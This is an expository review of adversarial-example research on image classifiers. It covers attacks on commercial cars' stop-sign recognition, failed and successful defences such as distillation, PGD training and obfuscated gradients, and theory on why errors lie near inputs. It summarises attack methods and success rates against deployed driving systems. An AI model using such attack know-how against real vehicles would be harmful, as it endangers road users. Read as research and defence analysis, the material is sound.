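The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, both involving stop sign recognition on the same car, it worked all three times. That car was more vulnerable to transferred attacks than academic models usually are, and Wang and colleagues could not tell why. The 2022 attack, which had the best record on academic models and had once fooled an unnamed commercial car, failed on all four cars.

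Part of the reason may be that cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove on. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign until they had passed the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment of the approach, because the car can store the sign after detecting it for one second.

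Suppose the car's approach consists of m stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and an attack works in each stretch with probability p, independently of the others. An attack that hides a sign must work in every stretch, so it succeeds with probability pᵐ. One that makes the car see a nonexistent sign has to work in at least one stretch, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. With p at 50% and five stretches, these probabilities are about 3% and 97%.

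Wang and colleagues also measured how well the three attacks work at different distances, using printed signs outdoors and the detectors each attack was made for. The last row gives their estimate of how often the attack would hide the sign from a car with this kind of memory throughout its approach.

| Distance from the sign | Attack of 2018 | Attack of 2019 | Attack of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
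| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Whole approach | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

These figures partly support Lu and colleagues. Even attacks designed to work from many distances can have ranges in which they mostly fail, and a car that drives through such a range will detect the sign. Lu and colleagues relied on most frames being correct, but a car that remembers earlier detections needs far fewer correct frames. However, the 2019 attack hid the sign in more than half of the frames at every distance, so not every attack has such a weak range.

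Memory can't fully explain the 28 failures, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, and the car that two attacks fooled did remember stop signs. Poor transfer from the substitute models would explain both facts more simply. The tests also have limits as a guide to real traffic. The cars moved at 5 miles an hour, always on sunny afternoons, and the researchers had to reconstruct the attacks because the original code was not public.

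Attacks that make a car detect a sign that isn't there have done much better, as expected if the car remembers signs it has detected. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make images that could pass for logos or graffiti but that recognition systems classify as stop signs or speed limit signs. They report a success rate of 97% on the commercial systems of two leading car brands, and an average of 83.3% across tests that varied the distance, angle, lighting and sign.

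Such a picture resembles the fooling images of 2014 more than an adversarial example in the narrow sense, because it doesn't start from a sign that the car had read correctly and nothing keeps it close to one. Some pictures of this type aren't clearly errors. When Ma and colleagues showed people the output of an earlier image-generator attack, 68% of them also took it for a real traffic sign. For small changes to a genuine sign, the relevant result is still the 2 successes in 30 that Wang and colleagues found, which mainly measures how well attacks transfer to unknown systems. Nobody outside the manufacturers could search those networks directly, so the result provides little evidence about how close the nearest error lies to a picture of a stop sign.

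## 2014 to 2018: attempts to remove the errors and what they showed

Most explanations of adversarial examples suggest a remedy. If networks fail because they are too linear, making them less linear should help, and if they fail on inputs off the data manifold, moving those inputs back onto it should help. Between 2014 and 2018, researchers tried many such remedies. Most seemed to work at first, and researchers took several years to learn how to tell whether a remedy had reduced the number of adversarial examples or only made them harder to find.

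### Training on one-step examples

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks could resist adversarial examples even though linear classifiers could not. A linear score changes at the same rate everywhere, so it can't stay constant around one training picture and still differ at another. A network with a hidden layer and enough units can approximate any reasonable function, including one that stays constant under all allowed changes to each picture, but ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn such a function.

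They therefore changed what training asks for. Their version of adversarial training minimises the average of two losses, one on the original picture and one on its fast-gradient version:

½·L(θ, x, y) + ½·L(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y).

Training generates new altered pictures at every step, using the network's current parameters. The search of 2013 would have been too slow for this. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the network's error on fast-gradient examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its confidence in the remaining mistakes was still high, averaging 81.4%. Its error on ordinary digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network reached 0.78%.

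The 17.9% figure was measured with the same one-step method that produced the training examples, so it is a poor guide to how many errors remain. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with one-step examples in half of each batch, then tested it with both one-step and iterative attacks. Mądry and colleagues later ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy when each pixel can change by up to 16 grey levels for ImageNet and 8 for CIFAR-10.

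| Network and training | Unaltered | One-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 78.4% | 29.5% | 0.7% |
| ImageNet, one-step examples | 77.6% | 73.9% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, one-step examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |

The CIFAR-10 network trained on one-step examples classified altered pictures more accurately than unaltered ones. Kurakin and colleagues had seen this on ImageNet and called it label leaking. The fast gradient sign method uses the true label to compute a simple, predictable change, so a network can learn to identify the label from the change. The effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label or took several steps. Kurakin and colleagues also found that the MNIST classifier of 2014 leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000, so leaking explains little of its improvement.

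A more general problem is that a network can satisfy one-step training in two ways, according to Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. It can become correct everywhere within the budget, or its loss can become so sharply curved near each picture that a single gradient no longer points towards the errors. Both make the training loss small. The Inception v3 network trained by Kurakin's group had taken the second way:

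- It misclassified 26.6% of one-step examples computed from its own gradient.
- It misclassified 36.3% of those made for a different network, Inception v4.
- It misclassified 64.8% when the attacker took a small random step before computing the gradient.

The random step even worked better than a second gradient step, which gave 58.3%. The gradient at the original picture had become a worse guide to the errors than a random direction, but it hadn't vanished. Its average size was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary network.

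*Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that one-step training can produce real robustness, but that a poor choice of starting point, step size or training schedule can make accuracy against PGD suddenly drop to 0%. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) records such a collapse on CIFAR-10 around the thirteenth pass through the training data, when accuracy against PGD fell sharply just as accuracy on one-step examples jumped. *SORA* (2026) still treats this collapse as a known limitation of plain one-step training.

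### Defensive distillation

Another idea was that ordinary training makes networks overconfident. It pushes the probability of the correct label towards 100% even for a picture of a 7 that looks rather like a 1, which may make the network's output change too sharply between training pictures. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues tried to make the output change more smoothly.

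A network's last layer turns raw scores z, called logits, into probabilities:

Fᵢ(x) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more equal. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature.
2. Record the probabilities that it gives for each training picture.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
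4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The second network learns that a certain 7 is, say, 60% a 7 and 40% a 1. Distillation cut the success rate of an attack that changed a limited number of pixels from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues attributed the drop to the distilled network's smoothness, since distillation could shrink the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰.

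Carlini and Wagner found that the tiny gradients stopped the search for adversarial examples without removing them. A network trained at T = 100 learns logits about 100 times larger to make up for the division by T. The average total size of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the temperature goes back to 1, the probabilities of the wrong labels are so close to zero that the computer rounds them to zero, and usually the gradient too. The attacker then has no direction to follow, as in OpenAI's thought experiment about a classifier that outputs only "airplane".

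Their own attack works on the logits, which this rounding doesn't affect. To find a small perturbation δ that gives the label t, it solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ).

The inner difference is how far the highest-scoring other label is ahead of the target. Minimising g reduces this lead until the target is ahead by κ, after which g stops falling. With κ = 0 the search finds an example just past the boundary, while a larger κ gives a more confident mistake. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, as in the 2013 search. To keep the pixels valid, Carlini and Wagner wrote each one as ½(tanh w + 1), which lies between 0 and 1, and searched over w. They made similar attacks that measure the change by its L-infinity norm or by the number of pixels changed.

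All three attacks succeeded on 100% of the images tested, for both distilled and ordinary networks. The table shows the average size of the perturbation needed to produce a randomly chosen wrong label.

| Network | MNIST, L2 | CIFAR-10, L2 | MNIST, L-infinity | CIFAR-10, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.013 |
| Distilled | 2.2 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. That is slightly harsh for CIFAR-10, where distillation nearly doubled the distances to the adversarial examples, but the resulting distance of 0.023 is still below today's standard perturbation budget of 8/255, or about 0.031.

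The clearest evidence came from varying the distillation temperature. On MNIST, the original distillation work had found that the attack's success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner saw the same decline with the old attack, but with their own attack the correlation between temperature and distance to the error was −0.05. Raising the temperature had made the old attack fail with no visible effect on how close the errors were. High-confidence examples made for an ordinary network also fooled the distilled network, and their success rate reached 100% when the confidence parameter κ was 40.

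The failure of distillation to remove adversarial examples counts against the idea that they are blind spots caused by overfitting, since training on softer labels was meant to prevent that overfitting. The evidence is modest, because nobody showed that distillation had reduced the overfitting.

### Training on the worst case

Mądry and colleagues went back to adversarial training and began by writing down what a robust network should achieve. Instead of the average loss on the pictures as they are, they minimised the average of the worst loss within the budget:

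min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over labelled pictures (x, y). The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. If the whole expression is close to zero, hardly any picture has an error within the budget. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures.
2. Start at a random point within the budget around each picture and run PGD against the current network.
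3. Compute how the loss on the altered pictures, with their original labels, changes with each parameter.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce that loss, discard the altered pictures and take the next batch.

Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although a different network would have a different worst case. Danskin's theorem justifies this for a smooth loss with a single worst point, because the gradient of the maximum loss then equals the gradient of the loss at that point. These conditions don't quite hold here, since the loss has kinks and PGD may miss the worst point, but the worst-case loss fell steadily in practice.

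The method depends on PGD finding nearly the worst point. If it doesn't, the method could fail the way one-step training does. To check this, the team ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different points, but the losses were very similar, with no outliers. This doesn't rule out a much worse point that gradients can't reach, but it makes it less likely that a gradient attack would find one.

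A CIFAR-10 network trained with seven attack steps per picture and a budget of 8/255 classified 45.8% of the test pictures correctly under a 20-step attack, compared with 3.5% for the ordinary network. Adversarial examples made for an ordinary network hardly affected it, leaving its accuracy at 86.0%. Later networks have gone well past 45.8% under attack. The same method, with a budget of 0.3, produced the MNIST network that kept 89.3% accuracy under the most thorough search.

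Training for robustness lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.2% to 87.3% on CIFAR-10, but only from 99.2% to 98.8% on MNIST. It was also much slower than ordinary training, since each update needed seven extra gradient calculations, and it required larger networks. A CIFAR-10 network with layers a tenth as wide fell from 92.7% to 79.4% on unaltered pictures, and some very small networks that could learn the ordinary task ended up giving every picture the same label. Mądry and colleagues attribute the need for larger networks to the boundary between classes, which has to be more complicated to go around a whole box of inputs at each picture than to separate single points.

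These networks were built from the same nearly linear parts as the vulnerable ones. Linearity may contribute to errors near correctly classified inputs, but networks with these parts can have fewer such errors than ordinary training leaves.

### What the MNIST network had learned

The MNIST result is less impressive than it looks. The team found that the robust network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. These filters computed max(0, αx − β) for each pixel x, with constants α and β, so if an attacker brightened a dark pixel by ε and it stayed below the threshold, the output was still zero.

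That trick suits MNIST, where nearly every pixel is black or white. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.3 or lower a white one to 0.7, and rounding to the nearest of 0 and 1 undoes both changes. Tramèr and colleagues report that such rounding gives similar robustness with no adversarial training at all. Photographs have no equivalent shortcut, which may be why robustness on CIFAR-10 was so much lower. (Copying the learned tricks by hand isn't always enough, however. Mądry and colleagues tried it, and a simple PGD attack fooled the result on every test image.)

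The network's accuracy also dropped sharply once the budget went a little above 0.3. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) tried to fix this by training with larger budgets. When trained with a budget of 0.4, the network was 11.35% accurate on both altered and unaltered digits. Answering "1" every time would give the same score, because 1,135 of the 10,000 test digits are 1s.

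They also attacked the original robust network with perturbations that kept the L1 norm small. This norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and penalising it favours large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many. They made the examples using three undefended networks, then tested them on the robust one. In one setting, 94.5% of the examples fooled it, with perturbations that averaged 4.2 in L2 size. PGD needed an L2 size of 13.3 for a similar success rate.

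These errors occur on images far outside the L-infinity limit used in training, since the largest change to a pixel averaged 0.97, over three times that limit. Sharma and Chen argue that the digits still look little altered, so the limit had left out many images that people would consider similar. They judged this by eye. A test with human readers would have made the case stronger, because Sharif and colleagues' hand-edited digits show that changing a few pixels can turn one digit into another. Still, it seems clear that training against one kind of small change gives limited protection against other kinds.

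### Telling hidden errors from removed ones

By early 2018 many new defences were reported to work well against PGD. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine that the ICLR conference had just accepted, all from papers that argued for robustness against an attacker with full access to the model but offered no proof of it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means their design denied the attacker a useful gradient. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the budgets the defenders had set.

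Some defences contained a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. The attackers ran the real step when computing the network's answer, but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Other defences altered the picture at random before classifying it. The attackers overcame this by averaging gradients over many random alterations, the same EOT method that had produced the printed turtle. A few defences passed the picture through a long chain of computations in which the gradient shrank to nothing or became extremely large. The attackers defeated these with a smooth approximation or a change of variables.

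The table shows four of the defences without any added adversarial training. The budgets differ, so the rows aren't comparable with each other.

| Defence | Idea | Accuracy first reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Make the network less linear | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Move the picture back to the data manifold | 46% | 9% |
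| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Disturb the perturbation | 32.8% | 0% |
| Image transformations, ImageNet | Remove the perturbation | Over 60% | 0% |

Thermometer encoding directly tested the linear explanation. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Its designers hoped that these jumps would break the network's linear response, but the encoding mainly made the gradient hard for attacks to use. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack, which a new attack cut to 30%. Adversarial training alone did better, at about 47%, probably because the encoded network had trained against a weaker attack. The result did not rule out the linear explanation, since many small jumps can still approximate a linear response.

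The off-manifold explanation did worse when Athalye and colleagues tested Defense-GAN, which used the same idea as PixelDefend with a different image model. They found adversarial MNIST digits that the image model could produce, so even a perfect version of the defence would have left them unchanged. The real version moved pictures imperfectly, which disrupted some of the attacks, and they succeeded only 45% of the time.

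They also listed five signs that a defence is hiding its errors from the search:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones, which suggests that the iterative search is getting stuck.
- Attacks without access to the network do better than attacks with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some pictures, although it could simply replace them with pictures of something else.
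- Random sampling within the budget finds errors that the gradient search misses.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that a defence can hide its errors without showing any of these signs, but the signs would have revealed problems with several of the earlier results. Kurakin's Inception network made more errors on examples generated from another network than on examples generated from itself. Even the robust MNIST network looks doubtful outside the norm it was trained for. Mądry and colleagues had reported quite good accuracy against L2 perturbations of size 4.5, yet Sharma and Chen's transferred examples fooled the network at an average size of 4.2. The L2 search may have missed errors because of the network's learned thresholds, since a pixel below the threshold has a gradient of zero.

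Adversarial training held up against attacks within the norm and budget it was trained for. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy claimed for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, or for the one other defence that survived, which also trained on adversarial examples but made weaker claims. So training on the nearby errors can reduce them, while fixes aimed at a supposed flaw in the network's design mostly made them harder to find. This doesn't identify the cause of the errors, because training on them could help under almost any of the explanations. Adversarial training also left many errors in place, and the best CIFAR-10 network of 2017 was still wrong somewhere within 8/255 of more than half the test pictures.

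## 2018 to today: how rare errors can lie close to almost every input

Gilmer and colleagues hypothesised that a little ordinary error is enough to cause adversarial examples in high dimension. Nobody can write down the distribution of natural images, so they tested this on artificial data that they could analyse exactly, in work first posted as *Adversarial Spheres*.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

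The data are points on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. Each point is a list of n = 500 numbers. To draw one, the computer picks 500 numbers from a normal distribution and rescales them so that the point is at distance 1 or 1.3 from the centre, with equal probability. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. This depends only on the point's distance from the centre, so a perfect classifier exists, and points from different spheres are always at least 0.3 apart.

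Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million different points. It then classified 10 million new points from each sphere without error. To look for errors near these points, they ran PGD but rescaled the point to its original length after every step, so it stayed on its own sphere and kept its true class. The search did find errors, and on the inner sphere the nearest one it found was 0.18 away on average. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

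This counts against the hypothesis that adversarial examples are errors off the data manifold. Here the manifold is known exactly, and the search stayed on it. All points on a sphere are equally probable, so a defence like PixelDefend, which looks for improbable inputs, would have nothing to detect. Natural images may still have extra errors off the manifold, but a classifier can also have errors on it, close to familiar inputs.

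The errors also depended on the number of dimensions. With fewer than 100, the search eventually stopped finding errors as the networks trained. With 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error levelled off at about 0.7, and with 500 at about 0.18.

### Why even the best-placed errors are close

Suppose a classifier misclassifies a fixed share μ(E) of the inner sphere, and someone may choose where those errors go. Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman proved in 1977 that the errors are farthest from the rest of the sphere when they are gathered into a spherical cap, the part of a sphere beyond a flat cut. Theorems about which shape of a given size has the smallest surrounding region are called isoperimetric inequalities.

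On an ordinary globe with the equator at height 0 and the pole at height 1, a cap covering 1% of the surface starts at height 0.98, and most of the globe is far from it. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, the squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√500, or 0.045. Almost every point therefore lies close to the equator, whichever direction is called north. A cap covering 1% of this sphere must extend almost to the equator, so nearly every point is close to its edge.

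A single coordinate of a random point roughly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n, which gives the bound

d(E) ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n, approximately.

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ(E). For an error rate of 1% it is 2.33, so the average distance to the nearest error is at most 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. This limit holds for every architecture and training method, because the bound depends on the classifier only through its error rate.

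The limit on the average distance to the nearest error rises very slowly as accuracy improves. Doubling it to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from 1% to about two in a million. At one in ten million, the limit is 0.23. The trained network's 0.18 is fairly close to that, though its true error rate is unknown and could be far lower. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs, one of them with eight layers and 29 million parameters, on data sets of different sizes. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the limit, so the errors were not much nearer to typical inputs than the error rate made unavoidable.

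The limit disappears if there are no errors at all, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that comes close to eliminating them on the spheres. In high dimension, two random points on a sphere of radius r are nearly always about r√2 apart, which is 1.41 for the inner sphere and 1.84 for the outer. The method links every pair of points that are closer than a threshold just above 1.41. This links points on the inner sphere to one another and leaves points on the outer sphere unlinked, and small perturbations hardly change these distances. High dimension therefore doesn't make errors unavoidable, but it does make a small amount of error almost as useful to an attacker as a large amount.

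### Right answers from wrong coefficients

Why would training stop just short of perfection? Gilmer and colleagues looked for an answer in a simpler network that squares its hidden values. After a rotation of the input, its decision boundary is the ellipsoid

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the z's are the rotated coordinates and the α's are coefficients that depend on the learned weights. The network is perfect if every α lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. If any α is above 1, there are errors on the inner sphere, and if any is below 0.59, there are errors on the outer one.

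This network reached a perfect solution when trained on 50 million points. When it was trained on only one million, it made no errors on 20 million test points, and its error rate, calculated from its coefficients, was about 10⁻²⁰. Yet 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the correct range, according to the paper's main text (394 according to a figure caption).

On the inner sphere, the squares z₁², z₂² and so on add up to 1, so the left side of the equation is a weighted average of the coefficients. A random point's length is spread over all 500 directions, so coefficients that are too high cancel those that are too low. An attacker raises the average above 1 by moving the point towards the directions with high coefficients. Training on random points does little to correct the individual coefficients, since their average is already right.

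When the network started from a perfect solution, training lowered its average loss but raised its worst-case loss, and after 1,000 steps the search could find adversarial examples again. The training loss falls as the network becomes more confident on typical points, and the network gained that confidence by moving coefficients out of the correct range. In 2,000 dimensions, a network of this type could also ignore 62% of the input coordinates and still have an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴.

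### How far the theorems reach

Other researchers proved similar results for broader kinds of data. These results rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, if a set holds at least half of the probability, almost all the rest lies close to that set.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, applied this to every space with the property. If a classifier has a constant error rate, such as 1%, at least half the space is close to the errors, and applying the property again shows that nearly all of it is. Spheres, normal distributions, the unit cube and inputs made of n independent features all have the property. When the features are independent, an attacker needs to change only on the order of √n of them. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can find such changes in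 reasonable (polynomial) computing time. However, the pixels of a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether natural images have the property.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed instead that images come from a smooth generator. This is a function g that turns a list z of d random normal numbers into a picture, as many image generators do. Smooth here means that a small change to z makes only a small change to the picture:

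‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖.

If no class makes up more than half of the pictures, then for any classifier the share of pictures whose label changes within a distance η is at least

1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/2L²).

At η = 2L this is 83%. If the pictures are scaled to have a typical length of √d, then with d = 100 and L = 1, a change of a fifth of a picture's length is enough to alter the label of 83% of them. The result is about changes of label, not errors, so it also applies to a perfect classifier and to people. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that if human vision is robust to small changes, natural images can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

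Their assumptions also imply that adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of pictures, the share for which a single perturbation changes both answers is at most 2δ below what the formula gives for one classifier. Few earlier explanations had covered transfer.

Results from real networks support the theory less well. Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with d = 100 on CIFAR-10 and compared their limit with the perturbations an attack found. The table gives the size of change, as a share of the picture's length, that was enough to change the label for a quarter of the pictures.

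| Classifier | Error rate | Changed picture must come from the generator | Any change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit for any classifier | – | 10% | 10% |
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The Wide ResNet's nearest label changes were about 500 times closer than the theorem requires. Some of that gap may come from a loose estimate of the generator's smoothness, but the last two columns suggest another source. Fawzi and colleagues proved that anyone can modify a classifier so that the smallest arbitrary change that alters its label is at least half as large as the smallest one that stays among the generator's pictures. The modified classifier replaces each input with the nearest picture the generator can make and classifies that. In the ordinary Wide ResNet, the smallest arbitrary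 change was about 30 times smaller than the smallest one that stayed among those pictures. Geometry doesn't force most of that difference, so the off-manifold hypothesis still has some value for real images, even though the spheres refute it as a complete explanation.

### Spread-out data and concentrated data

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, worked directly with pictures as points in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and let U be the highest density of that class, compared with a density of 1 for pictures spread evenly over the whole cube. The chance that a random picture from the class is misclassified, or lies within an L2 distance ε of a different label, is then at least

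1 − U·exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

For evenly spread pictures, U is 1. An L2 change of 0.5, the standard limit for CIFAR-10, would then be enough to reach an error from 85% of the pictures, and a change of 1 would be enough for more than 99%. Both distances are small compared with the cube's diagonal, which is 55.

But pictures spread evenly over the cube look like television static. Suppose instead that the pictures of a class fit into a box half as wide as the cube in each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. Even with this mild restriction, U is at least 2³⁰⁷², and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26, some fifty times the standard budget. The theorem is also of little use for L-infinity budgets, the most common in experiments, because on the cube it gives the same guarantee for L-infinity as for L2, and an L-infinity change can't exceed 1. Shafahi and colleagues called the question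 in their title ill-posed, since the limit depends on the data, the attacker and the way of measuring changes.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked instead what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. An input is safe only if it lies deeper than ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class. In high dimensions, hardly any of a region's volume is that deep. For example, shrinking the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball from 1 to 0.99 leaves only about 4 parts in 100 trillion of its volume. So if a useful classifier is robust, the images of at least one class must be concentrated in an exponentially small part of the space.

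Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if, apart from a small share of exceptions, each class occupies its own small region and these regions are more than 2ε apart. The separation is needed because two classes could otherwise crowd into the same place. This result fits the wide gaps between classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and it is consistent with the earlier theorems, which give no useful bound for such data. But the proof gives no general method for finding the classifier, so attacks may still often succeed against every network that people know how to train.

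### The gap on MNIST

Gilmer and colleagues had already found a reason to doubt that their theorem carries over to images. To see how far a set of errors could be from the digits in MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical one. They made a flat cut perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most, placed it so that 1% of the training digits lay beyond it, and counted everything beyond it as an error. On the test digits, this set also had μ(E) = 0.01, and the average distance from a digit to the set was d(E) = 6.59. Their ordinary trained network made fewer errors, with μ(E) = 0.007, but d(E) was only 1.3.

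The spheres extend equally in every direction, so no place on them is far from the rest. The MNIST digits vary mostly along roughly 100 directions, which leaves room for errors at the far end of one of them. A theorem based only on MNIST's test error therefore couldn't guarantee an average distance below 6.59 to a 1% error set. The drop from 6.59 to 1.3 must come from the network, its training or finer properties of the data.

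The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues supports this reading. Its test error rate was 1.4%, twice the ordinary network's, but its d(E) was an estimated 5.0. That estimate is probably too high, because Sharma and Chen found errors by transfer at an average distance of 4.2. On the spheres, a classifier can move its errors farther away only by making fewer of them, whereas on MNIST it can do so by changing where they occur.

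### Errors in visible noise

Errors on noisy pictures may be more relevant than errors on clean ones. Networks make mistakes on pictures with visible random noise that people can easily see through. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues used these mistakes to predict where the nearest adversarial example should be.

For a flat decision boundary the prediction is exact. If noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value causes errors at a rate μ, the boundary lies at a distance

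d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

from the clean picture. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54, away from the original. So a network that gets 99% of these very noisy copies right must, if its boundary is flat, have an error 24 times closer than the copies are.

The formula assumes a flat boundary, which real networks don't have, so Ford and colleagues tested it on trained networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. They did this for ordinary, noise-trained and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, and for ordinary and noise-trained ones on ImageNet. For most pictures, the distance to the error they found was close to what the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors somewhat further away than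 predicted.

They also gave a theorem that needs no assumption about natural images, because it applies to the noisy copies, whose distribution is known. If a network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. In the networks they tested, the distances to errors were also close to this limit. The theorem covers only the copies, which already contain visible noise. The evidence that errors lie close to the clean picture comes from measurement.

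Because of this connection, defences can be tested with little computation by measuring their accuracy in noise. Several that had only hidden their errors from gradient searches, such as JPEG compression and random resizing, did not improve accuracy in noise, whereas adversarial training did. The robust MNIST network, whose learned thresholds make its decision boundary far from flat, was an exception. Its nearest errors were farther from its inputs, but it was no more accurate in noise.

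If the boundary is nearly flat, the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error measure the same thing, and neither causes the other. The result makes nearby errors unsurprising for a network that fails on 1% of very noisy copies, but it does not explain why networks fail on those copies when people don't. Training on noise does not fully prevent these failures. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures.

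### Stable to noise and still fragile

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) showed that images vulnerable to small adversarial attacks can withstand much larger random perturbations. They trained 45 networks on CIFAR-10, each to distinguish two classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. For every picture that an attack could change, they tried 2,000 random perturbations at one, two, five and ten times the L2 length of the successful attack. Even at ten times the length, when a person could barely make out an aeroplane, the networks still classified most pictures correctly.

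This result is consistent with Ford and colleagues, whose formula predicts it. If an attack of length r just reaches a flat boundary, random noise of length 10r in 3,072 dimensions crosses it about once in 70 million tries, so 2,000 tries should find no errors. The noise has to be about 24r long before 1% of tries cross the boundary.

Sutton and colleagues explained the effect with two balls of radius 1 whose centres are a small distance 2ε apart, and a flat boundary halfway between them. In high dimension most of a ball's volume lies close to the flat slice through its centre, on whichever side one cuts it, so nearly all the data of each class sit at a distance of about ε from the boundary. With ε = 0.05, 10,000 dimensions and evenly spread data:

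- at most about two points in a million are misclassified;
- all but about two in a million have an error within 0.1;
- a random perturbation of up to that length causes an error at most about three times in 100,000.

A perturbation that pushes one point clearly past the boundary also pushes almost every other point of the same class past it. The universal perturbations of 2016 behave similarly. The model therefore reproduces four known features of adversarial examples with a linear classifier and no flaw in its training.

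The model's two classes are very close together, however. In so many dimensions, the two balls share almost none of their volume, but each is a copy of the other moved by only 2ε, or 0.1. A change of that size can therefore turn any point of one class into a genuine point of the other, so no classifier could keep its errors much further away. In MNIST and CIFAR-10, by contrast, the gaps between classes are several times the usual perturbation budget. So the model explains why random testing misses nearby errors better than it explains why trained networks have them.

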